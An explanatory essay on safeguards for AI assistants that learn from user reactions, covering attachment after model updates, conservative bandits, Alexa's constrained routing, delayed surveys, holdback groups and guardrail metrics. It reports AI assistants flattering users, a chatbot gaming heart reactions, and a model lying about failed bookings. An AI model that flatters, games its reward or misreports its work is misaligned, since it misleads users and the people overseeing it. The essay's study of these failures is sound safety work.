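A feed can mostly show people only flattery that others have already written, but an assistant can write a new compliment about a user's own plan in seconds, always in the same familiar voice. People can grow attached to that voice, and then a change to the assistant may hurt them even if it is an improvement.

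Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a Harvard study of two such changes by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than the model before it. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two services, written in the 30 days before and after each change:

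| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Any unpopular update would produce angry posts, but the increase in posts expressing sadness and loss is harder to explain as annoyance with a product. The figures can't show how common such grief is, because people who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably more attached to them than most users, and the team measured the words they used, not their health.

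Other research suggests that users can become attached to one particular model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of protests over the removal of GPT-4o. Many of the protesters did not see a rival service as a substitute. The article quotes one user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions to such endings depended on whom they held responsible, how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion.

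This makes experiments on an assistant's personality riskier than experiments on a feed. A news site can show a reader an odd headline and return to normal on the next visit. A company that gives a user a warmer assistant for three months may not be able to withdraw the warmth without distressing them. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o, because the warmth that some users missed was hard to separate from the sycophancy the company was trying to reduce.

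### When people say what they want

A user can tell an assistant in plain words what she wants, which is a large advantage over feeds. She can ask for blunt criticism or say that she has changed her mind, instead of having to train the system by refusing things she enjoys, as users do in Shirali's model of a recommender.

The memory experiments suggest that such statements have a strong effect. When the simulated users in the study by Bensal and colleagues admitted their mistake during the first conversation, the share of later moral answers that followed the mistake fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0. The user's admission changed the notes, which the assistant's objection had barely affected.

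Models also agree inappropriately less often when a user seems open to being challenged. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate averaged 14.0% when the message showed that the user was open to it and 34.2% when it showed that she was not. Inviting criticism therefore seems to help, but people set on a bad idea are unlikely to invite it.

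## Safeguards on what the system may try

A company running a learning system has to decide beforehand what the system may try on users, because those most at risk are unlikely to ask for protection. Companies usually give the learning algorithm one narrow job, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In Meta's system for bidding on advertisements, for example, the algorithm only tunes the settings of an existing controller. The survey also warns that many studies labelled "real-world" report only simulations or replays of old data, and this caution applies to several of the safeguards below.

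Limits on exploration can't fix a bad reward, as the assistants trained on hearts and thumbs-up ratings showed. But some of these safeguards limit any change in a system's behaviour, whatever its cause, so they could also slow the failures that a bad reward produces.

### A budget for losses

A *conservative bandit* may explore only while its total reward stays close to what the existing system would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to try new versions of a web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. The rule is

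total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline policy would have earned so far

The baseline policy is the existing, trusted rule, and α is the share of its reward that the company is willing to lose. The limit applies after every visit, so the system can't lose heavily at first and make up for it later.

Suppose the existing page gets 0.05 clicks per visit and α is 0.1. Over 1,000 visits it would get about 50 clicks, so the learning system must get at least 45 and can lose up to five by exploring. Each visit to the existing page adds 0.005 clicks to the allowance for exploration. An unknown page might get no clicks, so the system counts each trial of it as using 0.045. Ninety visits to the existing page therefore allow ten trials. Once the evidence shows that the new page gets at least 0.03 clicks per visit, each trial uses only 0.015, and the same allowance covers three times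 as many trials.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm first picks the option that an ordinary upper confidence bound method would choose. It then works out what the budget would be after showing that option, using pessimistic estimates of everything it has tried. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it shows the option. Otherwise, it shows the baseline. The researchers prove that this keeps within the limit with high probability. The extra regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of options and to 1/α, so halving the allowance roughly doubles the extra regret. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data with five options.

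Wu and colleagues name dialogue systems as a possible use for the rule, but a limit on average loss does little to protect the person who receives a bad reply. Suppose an assistant's existing answers to health questions score an average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.1, the rule allows a loss of 80 points over 1,000 questions. An answer that gives a parent the wrong dose for a child scores 0, a loss of 0.8 points, so the rule would permit 100 such answers. Even with α at 0.001, it would permit one. If the parent gives the answer a thumbs-up for being clear, it doesn't count as a loss, because the rule counts only the reward.

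A stricter version applies the limit to each choice separately. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) distinguishes limits that depend on the system's history from limits, like this one, that don't. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) had clinical trials in mind in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*. Every treatment their algorithm tries must have an expected benefit of at least (1 − α) times that of the usual treatment. When the evidence is too weak to show that a new treatment qualifies, the algorithm gives the usual one with a small random variation and learns from the result.

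This protects patients better, but it constrains only the expected result, so someone who reacts unusually badly can still come to harm. The method also assumes that the expected reward is a fixed weighted sum of an option's features, so trying one option gives information about the others. Its basic form and the more recent *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) both assume that the baseline's performance is already known. None of this fits free text well, because while a dose 2% higher than usual will probably have a similar effect, a 2% change to a reply may remove the word "not" and reverse its meaning.

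Conservative bandits therefore need changes before they can be used for assistants. A company could use a loss budget to limit how much worse a new version makes its service overall, as long as it doesn't measure that loss by the same reaction it rewards. To protect individuals, it also needs to limit what replies can contain.

### Alexa's limits by subject

Amazon's Alexa is the closest precedent for an assistant that explores within limits. Alexa has thousands of *skills*, programs that play music, order goods or switch on lights, and often several could handle the same request. A component called the skill router interprets each request and chooses a skill to handle it. In 2022 Amazon described two versions of a router that learned as a contextual bandit, with estimated customer satisfaction as the reward.

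Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, combined two models. One copied the current router, and the other tried to increase satisfaction. For each type of request, the team set a minimum rate at which the combination had to agree with the current router, then calculated how often to use the copy:

share of requests for the copy = (required agreement − learner's agreement) / (1 − learner's agreement)

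If the learner agrees with the current router on 95% of requests and the required overall agreement is 99%, the copy handles 80% of requests. The learner handles the other 20% and differs from the router on 5% of those, or 1% of all requests.

Before each release, the team also estimated the new router's performance from logs. If the router failed any of the experts' checks, the release stopped and a person investigated. In a live test with about six million customers, the team trained four routers, one a week, with a minimum agreement of 90%. Satisfaction generally rose, although the fourth router did worse than the third. The team had predicted this drop from the logs but released the router because the drop was within the tolerance.

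The second version built the limits into the training itself. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, compared the probabilities that the old and new routers gave each skill. If the old router always sent "play some jazz" to one music service and the new one sends 10% of such requests elsewhere, their agreement is 90%. The training penalised agreement outside a chosen range, and it adjusted the strength of each penalty as it went along. In the most detailed set of limits, the ranges were:

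| Subject | Agreement with the current router |
|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% |
| Music | 90–97% |
| Knowledge | 80–95% |
| Everything else | 98–100% |

The upper limits force the router to explore. In music, for instance, it has to change at least 3% of its behaviour.

On about 40 million logged requests, these limits cut violations by an average of 78% across subjects, compared with training without limits. The estimated reward fell from 89.45 to 88.41, a fairly small drop. Some violations remained because the limits were enforced through a penalty, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

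The live test was simpler, requiring 99% agreement in every subject. Over a week with about six million customers, half of them in a control group, the new method raised the reward by 0.19% and reached 99.11% agreement. The older method of mixing two models, tested separately with the same target, reached 98.13% and did not change the reward significantly. This is good evidence that a bandit inside an assistant can improve slightly while changing very little. The evidence for setting different limits for different subjects comes only from logs.

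The limits also have a gap, because they only compare each router with the one it replaces. A router that changes 1% of its choices at every update could differ from the original on as many as half of them after 50 updates without breaking the limits. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well would prevent this.

A modern assistant would not meet the conditions that made the method work. The router chose from a list, so engineers could count how often two versions agreed. That count would not work for written replies, which almost never match word for word, even when they give the same advice. Alexa's requests also belonged to recognisable subjects, but the subject of a chatbot request may not reveal its risk. Somebody who asks for a low-calorie recipe, for example, may be recovering from an eating disorder. The loose limit on knowledge would also suit an assistant poorly, because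 some of the factual questions it receives are medical.

Amazon's approach still carries over if the company applies the limits to decisions instead of wording. It can count how often a new version spends money, deletes a file, or advises someone to see a doctor, and require the new version to agree with the trusted one almost every time on each. Counting how often the model endorsed users' plans might have flagged the GPT-4o update in the same way. Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that people have to define the categories and limits by hand. This would be much harder for open conversation than for skills.

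### Learning without acting

Microsoft's Personalizer, a service that let other companies add a contextual bandit to their apps, offered a more cautious way to start. In *apprentice mode*, as Microsoft describes it, the app kept showing whatever its existing logic had chosen while Personalizer learned to predict those choices. Once its predictions matched the app's choices 60–80% of the time, the company could switch to online mode and let the bandit choose.

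Apprentice mode exposed users to no risk, but without exploration Personalizer could only copy the existing logic, not improve on it. A company also could not use this mode to measure whether the service would help. A bandit that matched the old logic 70% of the time would change three in ten choices on its first day out of apprentice mode, whereas Alexa's live test allowed one in a hundred. Microsoft also suggested that some services start by exploring on 30% of decisions and reduce this to 10%.

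If the reward dipped later, Microsoft suggested returning to apprentice mode for a while. A dip would reveal that the system was performing badly by its own measure, but there would be no dip if the system had found a harmful way to earn more reward.

The guidance on where not to use the service has aged better. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* advised companies against using the service to rank loans, financial products or insurance based on data that customers can't see or dispute, partly because nobody can judge such a recommendation for years. It also warned against generating content to sway opinions about democracy and civic life. It told companies to think carefully before personalising consequential or irreversible choices, and to remove options that the system should never pick. A general-purpose assistant receives questions on all of these subjects every day. Its maker can't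 avoid them as an app developer could, but it can switch off learning from users' reactions when they come up.

Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer customers in September 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. It recommends an open-source replacement called learning-loop. Microsoft gave no reason in the retirement notices, so they don't show whether the safeguards worked.

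Exploring on real users can make their experience worse, so Pinterest moved the exploration into a simulator. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, used the company's existing recommender to predict how people would react, then trained a new system on those predictions with a stock of 100 million items. When the trained system went live on a video service, people watched 15.81% more videos for longer than ten seconds. Training in a simulator can therefore increase real users' engagement. But the simulated reactions came from a model of past behaviour, so the system could only learn about tastes that the old recommender could already predict.

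Assistant developers can use this kind of rehearsal to test new versions. A new model can write replies that no customer sees, and experts can compare them with the current model's. Developers can also try the model on simulated users, which is how researchers caught one lying about failed bookings. Rehearsal doesn't help an assistant learn about a particular person, because she can't react to a reply she never saw, and a simulator contains no information about her that the company doesn't already have.

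### Trying only harmless differences

An assistant can explore more freely if a bad choice would do little harm. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, proposes "persona exploration" for chatbots that learn from batches of real conversations. If a chatbot nearly always answers the same way, no one can learn from its logs what else might have worked, so the paper suggests telling the model to pick its tone, emoji use and reply length at random. A short list of styles, like the tutoring system's six teaching styles, also makes it practical to estimate how well each one works.

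Style matters enough to people to make such experiments worthwhile. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They then calculated how often users would prefer a reply picked from ten models over one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample:

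| Method | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick a reply to suit the question | 54% |
| Pick a reply to suit the question and the user's tastes | 65% |

On a smaller set of questions, just telling Gemini about the user's tastes won 68% of the time. In a simulation, the system learned from 40 choices between pairs of replies and closed 58% of the gap in value between the two methods in the table. These figures are predictions from a model of votes, and nobody has yet tested them on live users.

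In the same study, users differed widely in how much they cared about accuracy, as well as in their taste for length and tables. When the system picked replies to suit each person, it chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on an index where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70. A system allowed to learn every preference could learn that a user doesn't mind mistakes and give that user less accurate replies. Its developer should hold accuracy fixed and personalize only the presentation.

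Some features of presentation can also do harm. Links accounted for 42% of the benefit of telling Gemini about users' tastes, and a link can make an answer look well supported even when it isn't. Tone is even riskier, because warmth can become flattery and is hard to withdraw. Length, headings and the choice between a table and a paragraph are safer, although a short reply must still include any warning the long one would have. Within those limits, this safeguard applies to AI assistants almost unchanged.

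For anything more serious, the assistant's maker can screen each candidate reply before a user sees it. Editors can't approve these replies in advance, as they did with MSN's stories, so another model has to screen them, and it will miss some harmful ones. Suppose a service sends ten million experimental replies a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the screen catches 95% of those. Fifty harmful replies would still reach users every day. Training on their reactions could then reinforce whatever the screen misses, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

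Screening therefore applies to AI assistants too, with changes. On dangerous subjects, the maker could use MSN's method and let the assistant choose only from wording that people have approved, such as three ways of urging someone to call a doctor. On other subjects, the maker can screen experimental replies automatically, but wait to train on users' reactions to them until people have checked a sample of the replies that passed.

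### Asking instead of trying

An assistant can often ask people what they want instead of experimenting to find out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model could learn by asking. In the study, 388 people each spent five minutes explaining their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Some wrote a description, some labelled examples, and others answered questions from GPT-4, which then predicted their judgements on new cases.

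In most comparisons, questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference on the moral one could have been due to chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) deals with robots that assist people with paralysis, for whom every extra answer is an effort. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 judgements, and the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion. Participants found it much less burdensome to describe what they wanted in their own words, using 73 on average. Offering two drafts is a good way for an assistant to settle one uncertain point, but learning everything about someone this way would take too many comparisons.

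Learning what users want by asking them gets harder when they have more preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gave models a question to answer for a user with one, two or three hidden preferences, on subjects that included medical care and personal finance. The models could ask one thing per turn, and the user always answered truthfully. The models took more turns and succeeded less often when there were more preferences to find.

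A system can keep its questions manageable by limiting their subject. One of the systems tested in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks new users only how they want information presented, such as how much detail they want on a scale from 1 to 5. It records a preference only if the user has said something to support it, and leaves out any the user calls unimportant. An assistant that learned from behaviour would have trouble telling which preferences a user considers unimportant.

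### Whether the answers can be trusted

An objection is that people don't fully know what they want, so their answers will be incomplete. One participant in the 2023 experiment wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People are unlikely to state a complete rule for something more complicated, such as how they want to be advised about a divorce.

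This is a reason to follow up a question with examples. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 invent borderline cases for people to judge, which can expose gaps in a stated rule while they are still easy to fix. Similarly, an assistant asked for blunt criticism could reply, "Here is how I would put it; is that what you meant?" Behaviour is also an incomplete guide to what people want, as the guest who empties the bowl of crisps shows, but users can at least read and correct a stated preference.

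The other objection is that users' answers depend on which question the assistant asks. Most people would probably say yes if an assistant asked whether they wanted honest feedback, and also if it asked whether they wanted support and encouragement. An assistant that asked only the second question could flatter them with their apparent consent.

The 2023 experiment looked for an effect of this kind. People who had answered GPT-4's questions and people who had written their own descriptions judged the new cases similarly. But each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic, so the comparison could have missed a modest influence. It also compared group totals, in which shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

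Later evidence suggests that asking people questions can also make them more likely to accept an assistant's mistakes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat within limits on cost. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated limits. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

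The recommendations that followed questions also matched people's stated preferences, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-tailored answer. Participants were choosing in made-up scenarios and might check more carefully when spending their own money. Still, 143 of the 180 had said they always or often check details when they work with AI, and careful habits did not remove the effect.

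If questions make people more satisfied, an assistant trained on satisfaction could learn to ask questions even when it doesn't need the answers. Its maker should judge a question by whether the answer improves later advice, not by how people rate the conversation. The assistant can also repeat the user's firm requirements next to its recommendation, so the user can compare the two. To find out whether a question is leading, the maker can give different wordings to randomly chosen groups. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one wording is steering people. This test is also an experiment on users, but a mild one, because the assistant can show each person the preference it inferred from their answer before acting on it.

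With those precautions, asking people about their values is the best substitute for experimenting on those values, and it suits an assistant far better than it suited a news page. Asking works less well for interests the user hasn't yet discovered. A user who has never thought about bookbinding won't mention it, however well the assistant asks, but the assistant can describe it and let her decide whether to try it.

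## Safeguards on what counts as success

Limits on what a system may try can't fix a bad reward, so a company also needs better measures of success. The most direct way to get them is to ask users what they thought.

### How a few answers can score every video

The difficulty is that hardly anybody answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms fill the gap with a model:

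1. The platform asks a random sample of viewers about a video they have just seen.
2. It trains a small model to predict their answers from facts it has about every viewer and video, such as the topic and the expected watch time.
3. The model estimates the chance of a good answer for every video the platform might show.
4. The platform adds this estimate to the video's ranking score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe the usual ranking score as a weighted sum of predictions. With a survey included, it might be

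score = w₁ × chance of a like + w₂ × chance of a comment + w₃ × chance of a good survey answer

The weight w₃ decides how much the survey matters, so a platform can run surveys and still rank almost entirely by engagement.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Facebook seems to do better. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when Facebook's model predicts that a video matches a viewer's interests, it is right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the rules it replaced.

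Weak predictions are partly unavoidable. If clicks and watch time revealed what people would say, there would be no need to ask them.

### What surveys did for the platforms

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term user retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024.

Later tests have supplied some. Kuaishou's survey-trained system raised a seven-day measure of retention by about 0.04%. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-day test at Meta that raised sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Facebook tried its interest survey on more than ten million users and reports 5.2% more engagement and an unspecified gain in retention. Surveys don't seem to reduce visits to platforms, but the measured gains in retention are tiny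 and came from short tests.

Better long-run evidence comes from quality ratings, which paid raters or software give to an item regardless of who is watching. Cunningham and colleagues collect two cases in which the early result later reversed:

| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
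| Facebook removed some quality ratings for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

A two-week test would have led both companies to the wrong decision, even by their own commercial standards.

Whether surveying users helps depends on the question. Bakhshi and colleagues compared asking people whether they expected to return for similar posts with asking whether the video was worth their time. Answers about returning raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%, while answers about whether the video was worth the time did not improve it.

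The researchers count this in favour of asking users how likely they are to return. But someone trying to give up the app could truthfully answer "very likely", and a platform that picks its question by how well it predicts visits is rewarding engagement again. The question does capture some quality, since "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% in the live test and reports of bad content by 1.4%.

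### Why flattery passes a survey

A survey works as a reward only if people can judge what they're rating when they're asked. Most viewers can judge a 30-second video as soon as it ends, but someone who has just received advice about her marriage often can't tell whether it was good. If the advice flattered her, her rating will mostly reflect how it made her feel.

A thumbs-up is a one-question survey of this kind, and it can miss harm to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to label more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and identify those that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion or dictated a message to an ex-partner. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something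 false. The share was well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values.

Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users notice, but they may reward harm that feels like help. The evidence is inconclusive because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of waiting. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the buyer discovering that a television lacked the resolution she needed. Language models also supplied the ratings for training. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots for made-up purchases:

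| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

Users surveyed immediately would have rated the chatbots equally good. People who rate advice right away have to guess how it will turn out, so a chatbot can get better ratings by making them more optimistic. This doesn't work if they rate the advice after learning the outcome.

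A television's resolution is easy to check, however, but a simulation of how a divorce will turn out would be mostly invention. For personal advice, it would be better to ask the real user later. After three or four weeks, the assistant's maker could remind her of the decision in one line and ask whether the advice had helped her do what she wanted. By then the pleasure of a compliment will have faded, and she may know what she lost by the decision.

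Measuring outcomes later can also show that a real benefit is shrinking. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot were still less distressed than a control group after a month, but the difference was smaller than after a week. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that chatting with an AI raised people's wellbeing in the moment more than journaling did, but did not establish whether the effect lasts.

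Fewer people respond when questions come later, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up survey of Character.AI users. A quarter of those who did reply had stopped using chatbots, so the company needs a way to reach people outside the app.

A service with 100 million conversations a day that asked users about one in 1,000 of them, and heard back from 5%, would still collect 5,000 answers a day, enough to train a model that predicts the delayed answer from the conversation. But the assistant would then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions. The company should keep some of the delayed answers out of training and use them only to check the result.

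Survey responses can also serve as rewards for AI assistants, but the survey has to come some time after the conversation, ask about a particular decision, and reach people who have stopped using the assistant. Immediate ratings are still useful for catching obvious failures, such as an answer in the wrong language.

### How Google measured what its users had learned

Even a good survey can miss slow changes in people. To detect these, a company can keep a *holdback group*, a random set of users who stay on the old system for a long time. According to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook has a holdback group that receives none of the changes it is testing, to measure the combined effect of thousands of experiments.

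Google's advertising team refined the idea to study "ad blindness", the habit of ignoring adverts after seeing too many bad ones. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this habit. If people who get more adverts click on fewer of them, the extra adverts may simply be less relevant. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated the two effects. The figures in this example are invented:

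| Group | Adverts today | Adverts over the past three months | Clicks per 100 adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Normal | Normal | 10 |
| Fresh sample, redrawn every day | More | Normal | 8 |
| Long exposure | More | More | 7 |

The control group and the fresh sample have the same history, so the drop from 10 to 8 is the immediate effect of showing more adverts. The fresh sample and the long-exposure group see the same adverts today, so the drop from 8 to 7 must come from what the long-exposure group has learned. As a further check, Google gave everybody the same adverts after the experiment ended. Any difference that remained was also due to learning.

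The studies in *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) usually lasted about three months. People's willingness to click on adverts changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked drove this change. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to take account of this. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says that both users and the business benefited. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments at LinkedIn with a similar purpose.

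This is one of the clearest cases of a company finding that its short tests had misled it and treating users better as a result. It worked partly because Google's interests matched its users', which won't always be true. In a field experiment on Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of adverts, and people spent only 6% more time on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would have had little reason to show fewer adverts.

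### The same design for an assistant

Suppose a company wants to know what happens to people when its assistant adapts its tone to each of them. It could assign volunteers at random:

- The *holdback group* keeps the standard tone for six months.
- The *adapted group* gets the adapted tone for six months.
- A *fresh sample*, redrawn each day from other volunteers on the standard tone, gets the adapted tone for that day only.

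In the seventh month, all of them would get the same tone. The company would survey people at the start, after three months, and at the end of the sixth and seventh months.

A study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD in one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes 6,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD takes 40,000. To get 40,000 replies per group, a company must enrol about 108,000 people if 37% reply, as in the Character.AI study, or two million if only 2% reply, as on Kuaishou, and the few who reply may be unusual. Paying volunteers to answer would probably be cheaper. Adjusting for people's answers at the start can halve the number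 of people needed if the answers are fairly stable over time.

Six months is a guess. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that hardly any published research considers how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people, or how long the effect lasts. Since Facebook's result reversed sometime between one month and two years, the company should keep a smaller holdback group for two years.

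Some parts of Google's design don't suit an assistant well. Few people notice an extra advert, but many would notice if their assistant's manner changed overnight, so the fresh sample's reactions would include surprise. The final month provides better evidence, but withdrawing a tone people have grown attached to could distress them. The company could avoid this by moving the holdback group to the adapted tone instead, if the earlier surveys had shown no harm.

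Testing memory is harder still. To switch memory on for one day, the company must already have kept notes on users whose assistants weren't using those notes, and it should ask these users' permission before it starts keeping them. It must also give every group the same model updates, or it will be comparing an old model with a new one.

With these changes, holdback groups transfer well to AI assistants. An assistant's users have accounts, so the company can track them more reliably than Google could track browser cookies, which people delete.

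### Measures that must not get worse

A holdback group is only as useful as the outcomes the company measures in it. A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen, whatever happens to the reward. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to show the problem. For an assistant, four harms seem worth tracking:

| Harm | Possible measure | Main weakness |
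|---|---|---|
| Distress | A short questionnaire, repeated over time | People in crisis may not answer |
| Dependence | How people manage during a few days without the assistant | Missing a useful tool is not in itself a harm |
| Time lost | Actual use compared with how much people say they want | People remember their use poorly |
| Regretted decisions | A delayed question about a named decision | Some regrets take years |

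Narrow measures like these are more likely to change than general ones. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of unpleasant comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change.

Software can also produce measures from the conversations themselves. *Who's in Charge?* labelled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. It found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500, which is probably an underestimate because people seldom return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. The labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a fairly loose test because there were only four levels. A company could still compare the rates between the groups in an experiment.

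### How many people it takes to find harm in 2%

Averages can hide serious harm to a few, as they did with the invented late-night users who liked flattery. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users regret a decision they made on its advice. A new version raises this to 15% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and changes nothing for anyone else. The number of people needed in each group of an experiment is about

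n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the old rate and q the new one. Again, this gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The answer depends heavily on whether the company can tell who is vulnerable:

| What the company knows | Change it must detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who is in the 2% | 10% to 15% | 34,000 |
| A flag that catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 2% of other users | 10% to 12.2% | 86,000 |
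| Nothing | 10% to 10.1% | 1.4 million |

With the exact list, the company needs 683 vulnerable people in each group, which takes about 34,000 users per group. A test with 10,000 users per group would include only 200 vulnerable people and would miss the harm about two times in three. "No significant worsening" is a poor rule for approving a release, because a small enough test will nearly always pass it. The company should have to show that any harm to vulnerable people is smaller than a limit it set beforehand.

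A company should also choose which groups to check for harm before the experiment starts. If it checks 20 groups, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, which gives it an excuse to dismiss evidence of real harm. It should also decide beforehand who counts as vulnerable, because a warmer assistant may lead people to disclose more, which would change who is classified that way.

### The price of knowing who is vulnerable

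Keeping a list of vulnerable users is dangerous. A leak could expose their illnesses or addictions, and a system trained on ratings could use the list to find the people who reward flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* protected privacy by having software label and summarise conversations, so that researchers worked with patterns instead of individuals. Because it examined each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time, researchers could count crises but couldn't learn whether the people in crisis got better or worse afterwards. Finding harm to a small group requires linking a person's vulnerability to what happened to that person later.

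An outside research group, rather than the company, could ask volunteers about their health. The company would tell the group which experimental condition each volunteer was in, and the group would send back only averages. The assistant would never receive the volunteers' answers. However, people in the worst health may be the least likely to volunteer.

Another approach is to protect the most affected users without judging who is vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than lower the average. An assistant's maker could similarly count how often the assistant endorses each user's risky plans, and require that the figure for the top 5% not rise. The maker would still have to keep a count for each user.

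Guardrails and subgroup results carry over to AI assistants with changes. Large assistants have more than enough users but, like feeds, lack a safe way to learn which of those users are at risk.

### Penalties for changing the user

The most ambitious safeguard is Carroll and colleagues' proposal to penalize a recommender system for changing what people want. To calculate the penalty, a company has to predict what each person would have wanted if they had used a system considered safe instead.

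The researchers could check their model by running the same user again with random recommendations, because their users were simulated. They also point to the basic difficulty of predicting how people change under a system other than the one that produced the model's data. With a real person, nobody can rerun the six months to check the prediction.

Cunningham and colleagues describe six kinds of measure that platforms use, and none is a penalty of this sort. Such a penalty would be harder to build for an assistant than for a film recommender, which needs to track only tastes in films, because an assistant can affect a person's politics, friendships and confidence in their own judgement.

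A holdback group provides part of the missing information by showing how similar people changed, on average, without the new system. If the adapted group's wish to see friends fell by 0.05 SD more than the holdback group's, the company would have good evidence that the adapted tone had changed what people wanted. One such figure every six months is far too little to train on, because it doesn't show which replies were responsible, but it is enough to justify stopping a release. For now, then, companies can't use the penalty to train assistants, but they can use the comparison behind it as one more guardrail.

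## Safeguards in the user's hands and in law

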